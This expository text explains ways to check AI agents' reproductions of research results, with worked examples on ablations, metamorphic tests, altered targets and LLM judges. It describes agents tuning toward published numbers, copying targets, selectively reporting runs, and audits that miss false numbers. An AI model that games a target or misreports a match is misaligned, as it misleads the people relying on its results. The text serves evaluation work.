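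An ablation, which removes a component and measures the change, reveals whether the component is missing or has no effect. It often misses a leak of test images into the training set, because the leak raises accuracy both with and without the component. The number of runs needed depends on how much the component contributes. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, one run of each version is enough to see a drop of 4 points. To measure a drop of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1, the agent needs 2 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 50 runs of each version.

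Testing on a second dataset catches settings that the agent tuned to fit the first one, and errors that cancelled out only there. This requires at least one more training run and a published result for the second dataset. But a mistake that the agent shares with the authors can go undetected on any number of datasets. For example, using the gzip paper's generous scoring of ties reproduced the published accuracy almost exactly on nine datasets.

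### Relations that must hold whatever the result

A metamorphic test changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output. The tester doesn't need to know the correct accuracy, only how two results should be related. These are some examples:

| Change | What should happen | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same test images twice | The predictions stay the same, apart from rounding | Dropout left on during testing |
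| Put the test images in a different order | The accuracy stays the same | A prediction that depends on the other images in its batch |
| Give the training examples random labels | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | Scoring that uses the correct answer |
| Reword the questions given to a question-answering system | Most answers stay the same | A lookup of exact text in place of the model |
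| Convert the outcome of a regression from dollars to cents | Its coefficients become 100 times as large | A typed-in coefficient |

The random-label test would have exposed the gzip scoring. AG News has four equally common categories, so a program trained on random labels should get about 25% right. Under the original rule, which needs only one of the two neighbours to have the right label, the expected accuracy is

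1 − (3/4)² = 43.75%

Nobody would need to know whether the true accuracy was 87% or 94% to see that something was wrong.

Most of these metamorphic tests take minutes, though the random-label test requires another training run if the method involves training. They are good at finding bugs. Their main weakness is that they are poor at establishing which method the agent built, because a different method can satisfy the same relations. An agent that submitted the standard classifier in place of the new one would pass every row that applies to classifiers.

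### Changing the target

In the altered-target test, some fresh copies of the agent get the real paper and others get the version that says 81.5% instead of 79.5%. The influence of the target is

pull = (average with altered target − average with real target) ÷ (altered target − real target)

Suppose ten copies with the real paper average 79.4% and ten with the altered paper average 81.0%. The pull is 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.22, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a 1.6-point difference.

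The tester should also count how many copies report a match. If the method's true average is 79.5%, a faithful run will come within half a point of 81.5% about once in 740 attempts. If six of the ten copies report a match with 81.5%, the agent can evidently reach a false target more than half the time, so its match with the real target deserves little weight. A copy passes if it reports 79.4% and says it could not reproduce the paper.

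This test catches copying, tuning toward the target and selective reporting of runs. It misses mistakes that the agent makes regardless of the target, such as forgetting a component. It also evaluates the agent's general behaviour, so it can't identify what is wrong with a particular program. As with hiding a target, the tester has to change or remove the number everywhere it appears, or a contradiction may reveal the test. An agent that remembers the original paper may notice anyway. Twenty full runs are also expensive unless the experiment is small.

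In related experiments, Falck and colleagues used altered claims and Alizadeh and colleagues used impossible tasks, but neither group measured how far an agent's results follow a changed number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a similar idea to test graders. They took 1,351 numbers from agents' papers and shifted each by seven units in its last decimal place. A search of the agents' files found a match for 88% of the false numbers, while the program that also compares labels certified 1.3% of them. Running this test before relying on an audit takes little effort and shows whether the audit can detect false numbers.

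### Trying the method on new data

Testing on new data is the only check that can reliably show whether the original result was a fluke of its data. For the satellite classifier, someone could collect and label images of new places, then run both the new method and the standard one on them, since the new images may be harder. If the new method scores 72% and the standard method 70%, the new method still does better, even though neither accuracy matches the paper.

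A trial on new data catches overlap between test and training images, and results that depended on a lucky choice of test set. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an unfaithful program may also work well on new images. It also requires people to label many images. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right on 10% of the images. With 1,000 new images, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 1 percentage point, so an improvement of 2 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 4,000 images, the standard error falls to half a point.

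### Reproducing numbers and finding errors are different skills

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few results by rerunning the code, look for coding errors and propose further analyses. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to let ChatGPT lead without reading the paper or code themselves.

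| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only and AI-assisted teams matched the published numbers equally well, but the human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. A grader that recorded only whether a team reproduced the numbers would have missed this difference.

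Even the human-only teams missed many errors. Across all three groups, teams missed on average 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. Teams could reproduce the published result without correcting these errors, because the authors' code produced the same number with the errors still in it.

The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is a poor guide to current agents, which rerun social science code far more reliably. The results don't show whether current agents have improved as much at finding errors. The experiment also covered only 12 papers. Human checking isn't cheap either. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editing.

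### Does judging code bring back subjectivity?

The obvious objection to most of these checks is that they depend on someone's judgement, which a numerical comparison avoids. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found good evidence for this objection. In the benchmark they studied, the official judge of each paper's integrity was a language model, GPT-6-Astra. They regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and marking scheme. GPT-6-Astra had passed six of the 30, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

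When the official judge graded the same paper four times, it gave the same verdict every time on 90% of the individual criteria. An organiser who checked only this consistency would have thought the judge reliable, although a different judge would have doubled the pass rate. Both judges ranked the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order, so comparisons between agents may depend less on the judge than pass rates do.

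Narrower questions produce more agreement. Two people labelled 48 of the numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, deciding among other things whether a file entry supported the number in the paper. They gave the same label to 45. This agreement required detailed written rules, and the first person changed four labels after a review of whether they followed the rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 labels stayed the same.

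The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust an overall score for code quality, but a weaker reason to ignore a specific finding. If a judge reports that the paper specifies a batch size of 768 but line 40 of the program sets it to 64, anyone can check both. Several of the other checks need no more judgement than matching does, such as comparing the predictions from two scoring runs or using a program to search for duplicated images. A sensible grader would keep the numerical comparison, report the other checks separately, and ask the judge to cite the passage and the line of code behind every reported problem.

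### One match, checked seven ways

Suppose the new training method in the running example adds an extra term to the loss. The paper reports 79.5% with the term and 77.5% without it, but omits the learning rate. An agent that can see the target tries eight learning rates and reports the one that gives 79.3%. The user then checks the reproduction, starting with the cheapest checks:

| Check | Result | Verdict so far |
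|---|---|---|
| Final number | 79.3%, against 79.5% in the paper | Match |
| Provenance | The number comes from a logged run on the full test set | Accept |
| Code against paper | Every stated component and setting is in the code | Accept |
| Intermediate quantities | The numbers of images and weights agree with the paper | Accept |
| Metamorphic tests | Predictions repeat exactly, and random labels give 10% accuracy | Accept |
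| Second dataset | 90.7%, against 91.0% in the paper | Accept |
| Ablation | Removing the extra term leaves accuracy at 79.3%, not about 2 points lower | Reject |

Given the same seed, the program makes identical predictions with and without the extra term. The user finds that the name of the setting that controls the term's strength is misspelt in the configuration file, so the program ignores it and uses the default of zero. The code calculates the extra term correctly, multiplies it by zero and adds it to the loss. A judge comparing the code with the paper could easily overlook this, because the formula is right and the configuration file contains the right value.

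The agent has therefore trained the standard method and raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 79.3% by choosing a better learning rate. The second dataset did not reveal this because the paper reports only a 0.4-point difference between the two methods there, which is less than the user's tolerance of half a point. Testing the program on new satellite images would probably not have revealed it either, since the program is a good classifier. Altering the target might have shown that the agent was tuning toward the published number, but not that the extra term had no effect.

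The ablation took one extra training run. If a better learning rate brings the standard method to 79.3%, the paper's published improvement of 2 points may come mostly from how the authors tuned the two methods. But the agent chose its learning rate by looking at test accuracy, so the 79.3% may be slightly too high. To find out, the user would have to correct the misspelt name, tune both methods equally on separate validation images, and compare them again.
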